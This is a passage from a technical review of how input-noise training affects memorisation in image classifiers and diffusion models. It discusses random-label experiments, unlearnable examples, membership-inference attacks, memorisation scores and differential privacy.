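- dropout in the network or on the input, with rates from 0 to 0.9
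- weight decay, from 0 to 1
- dropout combined with adversarial training

For each regulariser, Arpit and colleagues plotted how well the network fitted random labels against its best validation accuracy on real ones. A flat curve means that the regulariser can reduce memorisation without hurting learning from real labels. They conclude that dropout did this best, especially when combined with adversarial training. Input noise was therefore less effective than dropout, though their discussion of the curves gives no figures for it.

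The strength of the noise in this comparison is uncertain. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 5 would obscure the image completely, and any network would struggle to fit its label. Elsewhere in the paper, Arpit and colleagues refer to a scale from 0 to 255, on which 5 is equivalent to only 0.02 on the 0 to 1 scale. We can't infer what happens at σ = 0.1 from this result until we know which scale the comparison used.

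The choice of architecture may also make regularisers look more effective in this comparison than they would with other designs. Arpit and colleagues used a small relative of AlexNet, modelled on the one that Zhang and colleagues used. AlexNet failed to fit random labels under weight decay, while Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted them. Arpit and colleagues say that regularisers limit the speed of memorisation, which is a weaker claim than saying that they prevent it.

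Dropout may prevent memorisation better than input noise because it disrupts the hidden units that a network would use to recognise a particular photograph, whereas noisy photographs remain about as easy to tell apart as clean ones. This would also fit with noise giving the ideal classifier only weak protection.

Mixing correct and incorrect labels in one training set makes a more realistic test. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses this approach to test a regulariser aimed specifically at memorisation. The regulariser adds an extra output that is trained to predict random labels from the network's features, and penalises features that make this possible. The test used a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomised. As the penalty increased, the transformer fitted fewer of the wrong labels, while its training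 accuracy on the correctly labelled images stayed high. Test accuracy peaked at one of the strong penalty settings. The same measurements on networks trained on noisy images, over a range of known noise levels, would show whether image noise also selectively reduces the fitting of wrong labels or makes all labels harder to fit.

### Fitting random labels despite augmentation

In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) repeated the random-label experiment with strong augmentation. They used random crops, colour changes, conversion to greyscale, flips and mixup, which blends two images and their labels. They did not use pixel noise, but otherwise trained as in noise augmentation, applying new random changes on every pass.

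The networks still fitted every random label on the original training images, but they took much longer to do so. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 made no visible progress for about 3,000 epochs, then its training loss began to fall rapidly. Most image classifiers train for a few hundred epochs at most, and an experiment of that length would have wrongly suggested that augmentation prevents memorisation.

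Augmentation also changed the features the networks learned. To measure this, Anagnostidis and colleagues removed the last layers and used the output of the remaining layers as each image's features. They then classified each test image by the true labels of its 20 nearest training images in feature space. The table shows the accuracy of this method for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| How the network trained | Accuracy using its features |
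|---|---|
| Not at all | 40.6% |
| Random labels, no augmentation | 12.4% |
| Random labels with augmentation | 76.2% |
| True labels, no augmentation | 83.6% |
| True labels with augmentation | 91.3% |

Fitting random labels without augmentation ruined the network's features. With augmentation, only the last layers stored the random labels. The early layers learned features that were far more useful than those of an untrained network, though still clearly worse than those learned from true labels. Anagnostidis and colleagues call this benign memorisation.

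Their explanation is that augmentation creates more distinct images than the network can memorise separately. To test it, they gave every augmented copy its own random label. The labels became harder to fit as the number of copies grew, and eventually the network could not fit them within 5,000 epochs. When all copies of an image share one label, the network can learn to treat them as the same image, so it still has to memorise only one label per photograph.

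How similar the copies are matters more than whether they show the same kind of object. In another test, Anagnostidis and colleagues started with 1,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images and replaced the augmented copies of each with up to 50 different photographs of the same true class. The features scored 12.4%, compared with 54.7% for ordinary augmentation.

Pixel noise probably affects learned features less than crops and colour changes do. A network can easily treat noisy copies as the same image, since averaging neighbouring pixels removes most of the noise. It has to learn something about objects to ignore a crop or a change of colour. Anagnostidis and colleagues found that stronger augmentation led to better features, which fits this view. They also describe a toy model in which Gaussian noise affects only the parts of the input that contain no information about the class, whereas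 noise on a photograph affects the useful parts as well.

In their survey of memorisation, Wei and colleagues cite this study as evidence that augmentation reduces memorisation. That is true only if "memorisation" refers to the features, because the networks still memorised all the labels that had no connection to the images. Wei and colleagues also say that explicit regularisers prevented networks from memorising random labels in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, but most of the regularised networks in those experiments fitted the labels well. Wei and colleagues are more justified in saying that it is unknown whether augmentation and regularisation hinder the learning of rare, unusual images in ordinary training. Memorisation scores address that question more directly.

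### Whether memorised labels depend on fine detail

Adding noise to training images makes networks much less sensitive to high frequencies, so this would hinder memorisation if networks needed those frequencies to tell the training images apart.

Wang and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one with the true labels and one with shuffled labels. The shuffled-label network needed 300 epochs to reach a training accuracy comparable to the other's after 100. Throughout training, they also tested both networks on low-pass versions of the training images. After one epoch, the true-label network classified about 40% of the images correctly when only the lowest frequencies were left. The shuffled-label network learned almost nothing that it could use on these images. Wang and colleagues conclude that a memorising network learns low frequencies no more readily than high ones, whereas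 a network trained normally learns the low ones first.

The conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't imply that memorisation requires high frequencies. The network trained on complete images, and the filter removed much of each one. The network could therefore fail to give the memorised label for a filtered image even if it had relied mostly on broad shapes.

Another of their experiments suggests that a network can memorise training images from low frequencies alone. The network that trained only on the lowest frequencies, about 50 of the 1,024 cells in the Fourier grid, fitted 96.7% of its training labels but classified only 61.7% of complete test images correctly. Even allowing for the mismatch between filtered training images and complete test images, it probably fitted many of the training labels through features of individual images, without any fine detail.

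Even if fine detail accounted for half of the squared distance between two photographs, their low-frequency versions would still lie about 14 apart. By the detection formula, the chance of confusing them at σ = 0.1 would be $\Phi(-70)$, which is practically zero. A network that ignored all fine detail could therefore identify every training image by its broad areas of light and dark.

Noise might instead restrict memorisation through function frequency, because a network that fits arbitrary labels has to change its answer often. Arpit and colleagues measured this with the critical sample ratio, the share of images for which a very small change in the pixels alters the predicted class. They searched for such changes with an adversarial attack that could change each value by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255. The ratio on validation images was higher for networks trained on random labels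 or random inputs than for those trained on real data. When some labels were real and others random, validation accuracy peaked before the network had fitted the training set. The ratio then rose sharply as the network fitted the random labels, which means that more images lay close to a decision boundary.

Noise training penalises boundaries as close as these. A change of 0.3 on that scale in every value has a length of 0.065, and a flat boundary at that distance would flip 26% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1. But the noise acts only around the training images, and Arpit and colleagues measured the crowding of boundaries around validation images. On the training images the ratio first rose and then fell, because the loss keeps pushing images away from the boundary after the network classifies them correctly. A memorising network can therefore have boundaries far enough from its training images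 to keep the noisy loss low.

Networks also have their own bias against rapidly varying functions, and it may be much stronger than the effect of noise. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues softened CIFAR-10 labels by an amount that rose and fell as a wave with the length of the image vector:

$$S(X)=\alpha\,\big(1+\sin(2\pi f\,(\|X\|-\mathbb{E}\|X\|))\big)$$

Networks learned low-frequency waves almost at once, and wider networks learned higher-frequency waves more readily. None learned the highest frequencies, which went up to 0.1 cycles per unit of distance, within 250 epochs. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.1 would multiply the amplitude of a wave at f = 0.1 by $\exp(-2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2)$, a loss of only 0.2%. If the pixels had first been rescaled to a standard deviation of one, the loss would be about 3%. Ordinary noise would therefore barely blur even the waves that the networks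 failed to learn in 250 epochs.

### Planted pixel patterns

Some researchers try to protect personal photographs by adding pixel patterns that are easier to learn than the pictures themselves. A model trained on these altered images, called unlearnable examples, relies on the patterns and does badly on ordinary images. Unlearnable examples can be used to test whether noise can erase a precise arrangement of pixels, but they are an imperfect test of memorisation because many images of a class usually share the same pattern.

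In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed a single pixel in every CIFAR-10 training image. All images of a class got the same colour at the same position, chosen to differ strongly and consistently from the original pixels. A ResNet-18 trained on these images scored 15.6% on ordinary test images, compared with 94.0% after normal training. The network had learned to use the changed pixels to classify images. When Wu and colleagues moved these pixels to images of other classes, it predicted the class the pixel had marked in training 72% of the time.

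The effect of a countermeasure depended on the shape of the pattern. When the pattern was a single strongly altered pixel, Cutout, which covers part of each image, raised accuracy to 61.7%, and RandAugment, which applies a varied mixture of transformations, raised it to 71.2%. Adversarial training did not help, and accuracy was 11.1%. When the pattern was faint and spread over the whole image, accuracy was 83.0% with adversarial training but only 25.8% with Cutout. Adversarial training allows a small change in every pixel value, which is enough to cancel a faint pattern but not a single strongly altered pixel.

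*Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2024) reports a comparison that includes Gaussian noise, which Wu and colleagues did not try. It also uses a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table gives percentage accuracy on ordinary test images. Most of the patterns change each pixel value by at most 8/255.

| Pattern in the training images | No countermeasure | Gaussian noise | Cutout | Median filter |
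|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6 | 88.7 | 95.0 | 86.6 |
| One pixel per class | 16.5 | 36.7 | 89.7 | 86.9 |
| Error-minimising pattern | 10.1 | 33.0 | 10.0 | 24.3 |
| Adversarial perturbations (TAP) | 25.9 | 88.7 | 32.7 | 65.1 |
| Synthetic separable pattern (LSP) | 19.1 | 19.3 | 19.9 | 29.9 |
| Hidden picture, same for the whole class | 10.1 | 30.2 | 10.0 | 15.6 |
| Hidden picture, texture varies by image | 12.9 | 65.1 | 14.0 | 25.6 |

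Noise completely neutralised the adversarial perturbations, as accuracy matched that for unaltered images with noise. It had no effect on the LSP pattern and only a modest effect on the single pixel. Converting the LSP images to greyscale raised accuracy to 82.5%, which suggests that the pattern consists largely of colour differences that noise leaves visible.

The detection formula explains the failures better than the success. A change of 8/255 in every value has a length of 1.7, the same as turning one pixel from black to white. At σ = 0.1, a detector that knew the pattern would practically never miss it. The notation for the noise, $\mathcal N(0,0.1)$, could also mean a variance of 0.1, or σ ≈ 0.32, but the error rate would still be only about 0.3%. So the adversarial perturbations were still detectable under the noise. Detectability limits which patterns a network can use, but which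 of them it does use depends on how easy they are to learn. The noise probably made the perturbations harder to learn than the pictures, so the network learned the pictures.

The two hidden-picture rows are the most relevant to memorisation. The pattern in these tests was a faint second photograph, either identical for all images of a class or with the same outline but a different texture in each. Noise weakened the pattern's effect much more when the textures varied. The difference was similar on CIFAR-100, where noise raised accuracy from 7.8% to 52.4% with varying textures and from 1.2% to 19.9% with identical ones. On a 100-class part of ImageNet, however, accuracy with noise was lower for varying textures (19.0%) than for identical ones (27.5%). The CIFAR results suggest that noise suppresses details that vary between images more than details that a whole class shares. They don't show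 whether this extends to details found in only one image, because the varying pictures still shared an outline.

*Unlearnable Examples* (2021) reports a similar result for other kinds of augmentation. Cutout, mixup and related methods partly removed patterns computed separately for each image, but were far less effective against patterns shared by all images in a class. A class-wide pattern recurs in thousands of images, so training reinforces it at every step.

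Two details limit the evidence from the 2024 comparison. It lists Gaussian noise as preprocessing rather than augmentation, so each image may have had the same noise on every pass, and a network could then have memorised the noise along with the image. One row for CIFAR-100 also looks wrong. With the error-minimising pattern, a Gaussian blur raised accuracy from 2.8% to 73.5%, even though the blur was too narrow to alter the image noticeably and had almost no effect on most other patterns. The 62.0% reported for noise in that row is therefore also doubtful.

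Newer work adds little about noise of realistic strength. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) reports that Gaussian noise and other common augmentations hardly affected a new kind of planted pattern. The noise had a strength of 4, presumably on a scale from 0 to 255. That is about 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, much weaker than the noise practitioners use for robustness. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) compares several augmentations, including rotation, greyscale, Cutout and mixup, but not pixel noise. It also finds that planted patterns make networks behave more like linear models. This helps explain why noise so often fails against these patterns. The best detector for a known pattern in Gaussian noise is linear, so a network needs nothing more complicated to keep using the pattern.

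## Membership inference and memorisation scores in noise-trained classifiers

Two studies of noise-trained classifiers found different effects of noise on how hard it is to tell which images were in the training set. In one, strong multiplicative noise greatly weakened a simple membership-inference attack. In the other, very weak Gaussian noise made no difference to a more powerful attack. These results are compatible, but they don't show how well noise of ordinary strength protects against a powerful attack.

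### Strong noise and a simple attack

Kolomyaki and colleagues trained small networks on 10,520 CIFAR-10 images, multiplying every pixel value by its own random factor with mean one and standard deviation κ. To attack a network, they trained a second one, called a shadow model, on different images. They knew which images the shadow model had trained on, so they fitted a logistic regression to separate members from non-members using the model's three highest class probabilities. They then applied the same regression to the network under attack.

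The table gives the attack's AUC after 120 epochs of training. The AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5.

| κ | Comparable Gaussian σ | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.782 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.692 |
| 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.585 |
| 1.8 | 0.45 | 0.543 |

The middle column is an estimate. Kolomyaki and colleagues first rescaled the pixel values to average zero, and the factors then apparently multiplied each value's distance from that average. CIFAR-10 values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the typical noise is about 0.25κ on a 0-to-1 scale. At κ = 1.8, 29% of the factors are negative, and a negative factor turns a brighter-than-average pixel into a darker-than-average one or the reverse.

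Noise this strong lowers accuracy substantially, although the exact drop for the attacked networks is unclear because Kolomyaki and colleagues give accuracy figures only for larger networks. A convolutional network kept its usual accuracy of about 71% at κ = 0.2, and a fully connected one fell to 49.9% at κ = 1.8. They report a steady decline between these levels, but plot it without listing values for κ = 0.5 or κ = 1.2.

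Shorter training gave about as much protection as fairly strong noise. Without noise, the AUC was 0.578 after 20 epochs, slightly below the 0.585 with κ = 1.2 noise after 120. (The comparison may mix two architectures, because the text attributes the 0.782 to the convolutional network in one place and to the fully connected one in another.) Kaya and Dumitras (2021), in *When Does Data Augmentation Help With Membership Inference Attacks?*, tested seven augmentation mechanisms on three image-classification tasks and also found that high-intensity augmentation had much the same effect as reducing the training time. They found that augmentation chosen to improve accuracy did not reduce the risk, and that protecting against the attacks lowered accuracy. These conclusions concern the mechanisms as a group, not noise in particular. Showing that noise offers more than early stopping would require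 comparing the two at equal accuracy.

Like other confidence-based attacks, this one also doesn't account for how hard each image is to classify. Li and colleagues compared a similar attack, based on a classifier trained on shadow models' outputs, with the likelihood-ratio attack, which does account for difficulty. On CIFAR-100, their overall accuracies were close, at 76.5% and 80.3%. But when each attack could wrongly flag only one non-member in a thousand, the simpler one found 0.32% of the members and the likelihood-ratio attack found 25.7%. A falling AUC for a confidence-based attack therefore doesn't establish that the most exposed images have become safer.

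### Weak noise and a powerful attack

Li and colleagues used the likelihood-ratio attack to test noise training. For each augmentation method, they trained 128 networks, each on a random half of 60,000 images, so that every image was in the training set of 64 networks. They attacked ten of these networks, each time using the other 127 as shadow models. The shadow models were trained with the same augmentation as the target, which gave the attacker a realistic estimate of how noise changes a network's behaviour.

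Each table cell gives the percentage without noise, then with it. "Members found" is the share of training images that the attack detected at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

| Dataset and other augmentation | Test accuracy | Members found | Overall attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, crops and flips | 92.8 / 92.6 | 8.2 / 8.3 | 63.3 / 63.6 |
| CIFAR-100, crops and flips | 70.3 / 69.7 | 34.2 / 33.8 | 83.2 / 83.3 |
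| SVHN, crops and flips | 92.6 / 92.6 | 5.3 / 5.3 | 57.7 / 57.7 |
| CIFAR-10, none | 82.9 / 82.4 | 20.4 / 20.8 | 76.3 / 76.9 |
| CIFAR-100, none | 54.0 / 53.5 | 54.3 / 50.8 | 93.0 / 91.8 |

The largest change in the share of members found, from 54.3% to 50.8%, is well within the variation between networks (standard deviations of 10.7 and 8.6 points). At a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, again with crops and flips, the attack found 2.5% of CIFAR-10 members without noise and 2.8% with it. Crops and flips had a much larger effect than noise, more than halving the share of CIFAR-10 members found.

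Li and colleagues used a noise level of only σ = 0.01. They tried values up to 0.35 and kept the one that gave relatively high test accuracy. That is a sensible way to choose an augmentation for accuracy, but a poor way to find out whether noise protects privacy. If their pixel values ran from 0 to 1, this noise typically shifts a value by less than three steps on the usual 0–255 scale. The gradient penalty is proportional to σ², so at σ = 0.01 it is a hundredth of the penalty at σ = 0.1. The experiment is therefore good evidence that faint noise doesn't protect training images, but little evidence about the noise levels that make networks robust.

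Li and colleagues also tested two non-image datasets. On shopping records, noise changed almost nothing. On a small set of location check-ins, it lowered the share of members found from 52.4% to 43.0%, though the standard deviations were 9.6 and 6.1 points. The check-ins were also the only data on which noise clearly reduced training accuracy, from 100% to 97.1%. Noise may protect training examples only once it is strong enough to stop the network from fitting all of them, but such variable results from one dataset can't establish that.

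### Estimating the memorisation score

Li and colleagues computed memorisation scores, which compare networks trained with and without an image, for 5,000 CIFAR-100 images under three methods: colour jitter, deliberately wrong labels and adversarial training. They did not plot scores for noise, but their accuracy figures are enough to estimate the average. Averaging the definition of the score over all $n$ training images gives

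$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\text{training accuracy}-\text{leave-one-out accuracy}$$

where leave-one-out accuracy is the accuracy on each image of networks that trained without it. In this experiment every image served as a training image for half of the networks and as a test image for the rest, so training accuracy minus test accuracy estimates the average score. (This assumes that training accuracy refers to clean images, and the scores apply to a training set of 30,000.)

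| Training, with crops and flips | Average score, CIFAR-10 | Average score, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.072 | 0.297 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.01 | 0.074 | 0.303 |
| Some labels deliberately wrong | 0.072 | 0.281 |
| Adversarial training | 0.170 | 0.482 |

Faint noise did not reduce the average memorisation score, and stronger noise could raise it. Yin and colleagues' noise training lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.6 points, so the average score rose unless training accuracy on clean images fell by at least as much.

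The average can hide large differences between individual images. Suppose one network has a score of 1 for 7% of its training images and 0 for the rest, while another has a score of 0.07 for every image. Both average 0.07, but an attacker can confidently pick out many members of the first training set and hardly any of the second. The row for wrong labels is a real example. DisturbLabel, which randomly replaces some labels during training, barely changed the average score on CIFAR-100 but reduced the share of members found from 34.2% to 19.5%. Li and colleagues' plot of individual scores shows that it did this by lowering the scores of many atypical images that the ordinary networks had memorised strongly.

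The gap between training and test accuracy is a poor measure of privacy. Across augmentation methods on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between this gap and the success of a confidence-based attack, but only 0.22 for the likelihood-ratio attack. Noise that narrows the gap will therefore tend to look protective under a confidence-based attack, even if it does not protect the images most at risk.

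Adversarial training shows that a robust network isn't necessarily more private. Like noise training, it makes networks less sensitive to fine detail, yet the share of members found rose from 8.2% to 23.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 34.2% to 68.6% on CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues suggest that fitting the worst point in a neighbourhood around each training image increases that image's influence on the network. For networks trained with two common adversarial methods, attack success mostly rose as the allowed perturbation grew, up to 8/255. A variant that also smooths the loss with respect to the weights was more robust and leaked less (10.6% on CIFAR-10), so robustness doesn't necessarily bring this increase.

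Noise training requires only good average performance, so it need not increase memorisation as much. But the example shows that a network can become less sensitive to fine detail and still memorise more of its training images.

### Querying augmented copies

Augmentation can hide a training image from one test while leaving it visible to another. The simplest test guesses that every correctly classified image is a member. When half of the candidates are members, this guess is right with probability

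$$\frac12+\frac{\text{training accuracy}-\text{test accuracy}}{2}$$

Any augmentation that narrows the accuracy gap makes this test less accurate. For Li and colleagues' noise-trained CIFAR-10 networks, the formula gives 53.7%, whereas the likelihood-ratio attack reached 63.6%. A network can respond differently to members in ways the gap does not measure.

One such difference is that a network trained on shifted versions of a photograph may label nearly all of them correctly, but only some shifted versions of an unfamiliar photograph. An attacker who submits only the original image misses this. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?*, therefore designed an attack that uses the whole set of augmented copies to judge whether an image was in the training set. It outperformed attacks on single images, and it succeeded more often against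 networks trained with some kinds of augmentation than against networks trained without any.

A simple model illustrates the advantage of querying several copies. Suppose the network's confidence is one unit higher on average for members than for non-members. Confidence also varies between images, with a standard deviation of 1, and between copies of the same image, with a standard deviation of 2. If all of this variation is normally distributed and the attacker averages over $k$ copies, the AUC is

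$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\,(1+4/k)}}\right)$$

Membership inference reaches an AUC of 0.62 with one augmented copy of each image, 0.73 when averaging over ten copies, and 0.76 when averaging over a very large number. Averaging removes the variation from augmentation but not the natural differences between images. Removing those differences requires shadow models, as in the likelihood-ratio attack.

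*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker can infer whether an image was in the training set without seeing the model's confidence values. The attack submits altered copies of the image and records only whether each predicted label is correct. It outperformed the other attacks tested on networks trained with shifts, flips and Cutout, and the paper found that augmentation can increase leakage.

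Another version of Choquette-Choo and colleagues' attack adds Gaussian noise to the query images and uses the network's error rate to estimate how far each image lies from the decision boundary, following Ford and colleagues' flat-boundary formula. Suppose a member lies 0.5 from the boundary and a non-member 0.3. At σ = 0.2, the attacker would expect the network to mislabel about 6 of 1,000 noisy copies of the member and 67 of 1,000 noisy copies of the non-member. On non-image datasets, this version needed 10,000 queries per example to come within four percentage points of attacks that use confidence scores.

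This noise was part of the attack, and the networks had not been trained with it. The table separates the results for noise from those for other augmentations.

| Study | Changes to the training images | Images the attacker submitted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Crops, flips, rotations, other geometric changes, Cutout | All augmented copies | More successful than single-image attacks |
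| Choquette-Choo and colleagues | Shifts, flips, Cutout | Augmented copies | Augmentation could increase leakage |
| Li and colleagues | Crops and flips, with or without weak Gaussian noise | Cropped and flipped copies | Noise made no clear difference |
| Kolomyaki and colleagues | Multiplicative noise | Clean images | Less successful as noise increased |

Neither study of noise training used an attack that submits noisy copies of an image, so both may underestimate how much noise-trained networks leak about their training images. The underestimate is probably small at σ = 0.01, where a noisy copy is nearly identical to the original. At κ = 1.8, the clean image is very different from anything the network trained on, so submitting noisy copies might reveal much more.

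Results for crops are a poor guide to how much more an attacker learns by submitting several noisy copies of an image. A standard CIFAR-10 recipe shifts each image by up to four pixels in each direction and sometimes flips it. This produces only 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 versions, so an attacker can submit all of them. When training uses fresh noise, the attacker can't reproduce the exact copies but can draw new ones from the same distribution. Noise training also pushes the decision boundary away from images the network wasn't trained on, which could shrink the difference between members and non-members that these attacks exploit.

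Membership inference seems to work better when the queries match the training method. Li and colleagues found that submitting ten cropped and flipped copies of an image improved the attack on networks trained with crops and flips, but weakened it on networks trained without them. They conclude that multiple queries help only an attacker who knows the augmentation method, though they also cite earlier work in which noisy queries helped attackers who didn't know it.

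### A letter that occurs in one image

Membership inference and memorisation scores treat each image as a whole, but a privacy leak may involve only one small detail, such as a patient's name left on an X-ray. Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*, imitated such a detail by placing a letter of 5 by 5 pixels near the top left corner of a single training image. After training, they added either the same letter or random patches of the same size to other images and compared the network's responses. A consistently stronger response to the letter suggested that the network had memorised it from that one training image.

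In a direct test with known labels, the effect was small but measurable. For the most affected CIFAR-10 image, adding the letter to other images of the same class gave that class an average probability of 0.72, compared with 0.66 when random patches were added. Even when Hartley and Tsaftaris stopped training early to avoid overfitting, networks memorised the letters in some images, though the result varied considerably with the random seed.

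Regularisation did not prevent this. Hartley and Tsaftaris trained small networks with combinations of dropout, batch normalisation and data augmentation, and measured how much more the letter changed the predicted probabilities than random patches did. On MNIST, almost all the regularised networks had higher average scores than the unregularised ones. Regularised networks also scored higher on CIFAR-10, but a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST showed no significant difference.

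The averages include only images with a positive score, which weakens the claim that regularisation increased memorisation. A technique could reduce the number of memorised images and still raise the average score among those that remained. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of pixel noise, because it covers augmentation in general, combined with other techniques.

Still, noise of ordinary strength would probably not hide such a letter. If the letter changes ten greyscale pixels by 0.5 each, the length of the change is about 1.6. By the detection formula for two noisy images, an ideal detector would then miss the letter, or report it when it is absent, with a probability of about $\Phi(-7.9)$ at σ = 0.1, which is practically zero, and about 6% at σ = 0.5. Noise might still make the letter harder to learn, even though it would remain legible in almost every training copy.

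### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can affect the outcome of training. Take two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example. A training method $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $E$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[A(S)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S')\in E]+\delta$$

Here ε is the privacy parameter, not the image noise, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. If $E$ is the set of models for which an attack outputs "member", the definition limits the attack's detection rate to $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false-alarm rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, no attack can find more than about 0.27% of members. With ε = 8, the limit exceeds 100%, so it doesn't constrain attacks at that false-alarm rate.

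Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* that the differential privacy guarantee covers the worst case, holding for every dataset even if the attacker already knows all the other records in it. They add that this guarantee can be stronger than practical applications need, because real attackers may know much less.

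The same inequality limits the memorisation score. If a network would label an unusual image correctly 5% of the time without training on it, then with ε = 1 it can do so at most about 14% of the time after training on it, so the score cannot exceed 0.09. This limit protects the image but also prevents useful memorisation of rare examples, which is one reason why private training tends to reduce accuracy.

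The usual method, DP-SGD, makes three changes to each training step:

1. Compute the gradient separately for every example in the batch.
2. Clip each gradient, shrinking it if its length exceeds a limit $C$.
3. Add the clipped gradients together, add Gaussian noise in proportion to $C$, and use the result to update the weights.

Clipping limits how much one image can change the sum to a known amount, and the noise is strong enough to obscure a change of that size. An accounting procedure then adds up the privacy loss over all training steps, taking into account that each image appears in only some batches.

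Input noise doesn't limit how much one noisy image can change the weights, and an atypical photograph can change them in roughly the same direction on every pass. Li and colleagues' measurements put a rough lower limit on the differential-privacy parameter ε of their noise-trained networks. On CIFAR-10, an attack finds 8.33% of members at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The ratio of these rates is 83, so ε would have to be at least $\ln 83\approx 4.4$. For CIFAR-100 the limit is about 5.8. These limits come from one attack, and the true values could be much larger or infinite.

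In practice, DP-SGD has also protected better against attacks. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that only differentially private training and strong weight decay clearly reduced leakage for outliers, the images most at risk. Kolomyaki and colleagues compared multiplicative noise with DP-SGD by plotting attack success against accuracy. Its results came much closer to DP-SGD's on a deeper convolutional network than on a shallow one. Both comparisons used the simple confidence-based attack, which misses most of what the likelihood-ratio attack finds.

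### What a guarantee from input noise would require

One way to obtain a guarantee is to make the noisy images themselves private. Whatever a network learned from them would then be private too, with no need to analyse the training. Suppose an attacker sees $T$ independently noisy copies of an image and must decide which of two originals they came from, where the originals are a distance $a$ apart. Averaging the copies divides the standard deviation of the noise by $\sqrt T$, so the best possible error rate is

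$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{a\sqrt T}{2\sigma}\right)$$

To keep this error rate at 31%, where guessing would give 50%, the noise level σ must equal $a\sqrt T$. For CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and no clipping, this gives the following values.

| Difference to hide | One noisy copy | 200 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| One value changed by 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| One pixel changed from black to white | 1.7 | 24 |
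| Two unrelated photographs | about 20 | about 280 |

Guaranteeing that no one can tell which photograph was in the training set would require noise far stronger than the whole range from black to white, which would leave nothing to learn from any single image. Fresh noise gives a weaker guarantee than fixed noise because each new noisy copy reveals more information. The noise also doesn't hide the label, so a complete guarantee would require either using random labels as well or treating the labels as public.

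These noise levels are sufficient, but less noise may be enough because an attacker sees only the trained network and not the noisy images. Proving this would require showing that the randomness in the weight updates hides each image's contribution. That means limiting the contribution, for example by clipping gradients, and ensuring a minimum amount of randomness in every direction in which an image could move the weights. Input noise does not ensure this minimum. Multiplicative noise leaves zero-valued pixels unchanged, so completely black images would receive no noise. Gaussian noise always changes the pixels, but the resulting randomness in the gradient depends on the network and can almost vanish once the network has fitted an image.

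The proof would also have to add up the privacy loss over all training steps, and Kolomyaki and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not do this.

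## Image generators and vision-language models: training noise and the copying of images

An image generator can copy a training photograph, whereas a classifier outputs only a label and so never has to learn to reproduce an image. Diffusion models, a widely used type of generator, can copy training images even though they train with fresh noise at every step, because the noise is added to their input and not to the image they learn to output.

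### Noisy inputs and clean targets

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. At each training step, the program takes a training image $x_0$, picks a noise level $\sigma$, draws new Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ and gives the network $h$ the noisy image $x_\sigma=x_0+\sigma\varepsilon$. The loss is the squared error in recovering the original:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h(x_\sigma,\sigma)-x_0\|^2$$

Many models predict the noise instead of the clean image. *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes this standard objective. The two tasks are equivalent, because subtracting the noise from the noisy image gives the clean one. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and moves it step by step towards the network's predictions of the clean image while the noise level falls to zero.

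As in noise augmentation, the target stays the same on every pass, but here it is the exact pixels of a training image instead of a label.

With a finite training set, the denoiser that minimises this loss has a closed form, which *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) calls the empirical optimal denoiser:

$$h^*(x,\sigma)=\frac{\sum_i x_i\,\exp(-\|x-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2)}{\sum_i \exp(-\|x-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2)}$$

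This is the same kernel average as for classifiers, with images in place of labels. Suppose the squared distance from a noisy image to training image A is 10 less than to training image B. At σ = 10, A gets 1.05 times as much weight as B, and the output is a blurry mixture of many images. At σ = 1 the ratio is 148, and at σ = 0.5 it is nearly 500 million. As the noise falls, the average approaches a single training image. An ideal denoiser can therefore generate only images from its training set (*Sparsely Supervised Diffusion*, 2026).

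Real diffusion models produce new images because they fall short of this ideal. In a two-dimensional toy model, Kaiser and Kollmann (2026, *Beyond Sample Copying*) found that errors in the denoiser weakened the sharp pull towards individual training points. They also found that real models increasingly overfit at intermediate noise levels as training continues. With more training and larger models, the predictions made while generating an image moved relatively closer to the training data.

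### How often diffusion models copy

Researchers usually count a generated image as a copy if its distance from the nearest training image, measured using another network's features, is below a threshold. The share of copies depends strongly on the size of the training set. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports 98% memorisation for a model trained on 1,000 photographs from CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, and 29.2% for one trained on 10,000. In *Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Thermodynamic Singularity* (2026), pretrained models were trained for another 50,000 epochs on subsets of their original training data. After this, all generated images were copies when the subset had 100 images, and none were when it had 20,000.

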